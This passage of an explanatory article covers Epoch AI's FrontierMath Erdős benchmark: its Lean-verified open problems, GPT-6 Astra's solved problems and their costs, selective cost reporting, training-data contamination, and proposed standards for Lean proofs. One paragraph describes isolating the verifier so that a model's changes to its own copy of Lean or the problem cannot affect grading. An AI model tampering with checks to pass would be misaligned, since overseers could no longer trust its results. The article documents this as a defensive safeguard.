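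Some of the problems are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea could conceivably settle several of them. Three statements come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a statement for each. A proof that the answer is 6 would also refute the other two, so a single discovery could raise a model's score by 4.4 percentage points.

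Epoch AI verifies proofs with a program called comparator. The model works in one isolated environment, and comparator runs in another with a fresh copy of Lean. Only the text of the model's Lean file passes between them, so changes the model makes to its own copy of Lean or of the problem don't affect the verification.

The main remaining risk is errors in the statements. Fifty come from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems in Lean. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that the staff are not Lean experts, that the statements may contain errors and that they are looking for further reviewers. Adamczewski and Bloom also list Lean's kernel among the things they still trust and do not mention a second kernel. Epoch AI expects false positives from bugs in Lean to be extremely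 rare and easy to recognise.

### Two solved problems or five

In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and Astra solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | In the official score? |
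|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No, over budget |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, was probably the oldest open problem on Bloom's site. It concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

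Astra solved Problem 1 during the official run, but the solution does not count because it cost more than the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive, and attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded the solution to Problem 1, which had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra had planned its work around the wrong figures. Its budget tool showed about $160 when it had spent $300.

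The score of 2 out of 68, or 3%, estimates what a user would get from one $300 attempt at each problem. It looks fairly stable, at least for the two solved problems, since Astra solved both in every attempt for less than $300. Every success on the other three problems it solved cost more. The total of five shows what Astra can do with more money and repeated attempts, but it is not comparable with other models' scores because those models did not get the extra attempts.

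Astra's failures don't show that a problem is beyond it. Epoch AI completed two to five attempts at 56 of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, averaging about three each. If Astra had a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so a model with a 50% chance of solving each of Problems 74 and 126 would fail at both a quarter of the time.

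Selective reporting can hide most of the cost even when every reported figure is correct. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total. All the attempts together, including the failures, cost more than $220,000, about 140 times as much.

OpenAI had published a figure of the first kind a month earlier, in August 2026, when it announced ten new results from Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. It said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success, though Brown did not say how many.

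The benchmark probably underestimates the models in one respect. A model that finds a correct argument scores nothing unless it can also write the argument in Lean, including any earlier results it relies on that Mathlib lacks. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

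Verifying a proof also doesn't establish how much of it is new. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five solutions, but he and Adamczewski say mathematicians have not yet properly digested them. After a first look, they think the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three different arguments, while the two disproofs of Problem 1 are essentially the same. Bloom considers the proof of Problem 571 the most difficult, and working out how it relates to earlier research will take time.

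### When the open problems are no longer open

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The page separately lists solutions from official runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outsiders, and only those from official runs count towards a model's score. The total of 17 therefore doesn't measure how many problems any one system can solve within the $300 limit.

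Once a solution to an open problem is published, it can leak into the training data of later models. The models Epoch AI had already tested were trained on data from no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. For later models, Epoch AI can remove the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

That comparison is biased against older models. If Epoch AI removed all 17 solved problems, Astra would score zero on the remaining 51, because both of its official successes are among the 17. A new model that solved one of the 51 would appear to beat Astra, even if it could not have solved Problem 74 without seeing the answer. Failures are still informative because, as Epoch AI points out, a later model that fails on a problem an earlier one solved is presumably weaker in that respect.

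### Standards for a claimed proof

FrontierMath Erdős checks only the solutions that its own harness produces. Most claims reach mathematicians in other ways. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked but nobody has read. In December 2025, Rute argued in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that the Lean community had no clear guidance for people who claim to have solved an open problem in Lean.

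The file must first compile, and many AI-written proofs don't. It should also avoid extra axioms. Rute could imagine accepting an axiom in place of an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thought each such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

He also wanted each well-known open problem to have a challenge file, the trusted statement file that comparator needs, so that everyone would have the same target. Ideally, each file would use only definitions from Mathlib, which experts have already reviewed. Formal Conjectures did not meet this standard at the time because it relied on more than 4,000 lines of its own supporting code.

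Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI suggested making each challenge file short enough to paste into Lean's online editor. If someone claimed a proof, both sides could see whether it compiled and whether it changed the statement or assumed an axiom. He had in mind both cranks and journal referees who receive a paper with a Lean proof and do not know what they still need to check.

Other users pointed out that the Lean community's website already had an advice page called "Did you prove it?". Alexeev hadn't known about it and said it would have kept him from unknowingly posting proofs that used `native_decide`. He wanted the page to discuss misformalization, which he considered the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. According to a post by Tao, reproduced in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev had let Aristotle write the Lean proof for Problem 367 but formalized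 the final statement by hand.

Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from the many lemmas in ordinary papers. Experts can agree on one Lean statement of a famous conjecture and examine it thoroughly. For each obscure lemma, a referee has to compare the Lean statement with the paper, which is much harder to organise. Chow also wanted people to state which kind of adversary they are guarding against, since a persuasive AI model and a government with almost unlimited resources call for different precautions. Since the Collatz "disproof" of July 2026, a surprising result may also need to be checked with a second kernel and given more time before it is accepted.

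Buzzard doubted that the guidance would reach the people who need it most, because they believe what their chatbot tells them. A claimant who follows all of it can still repeat the mistake made with Problem 333, because none of the checks involves searching the literature.

The proposals also leave out failed attempts. In Nguyễn's discussion, Myers suggested running an AI system on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a given date, then reporting every success, every failure and every misformalized statement it exposed. Others could repeat the test as the systems and the collection improve. He cautioned that nobody knows how difficult the unsolved problems are, and that the collection favours areas of mathematics whose definitions are already in Mathlib.
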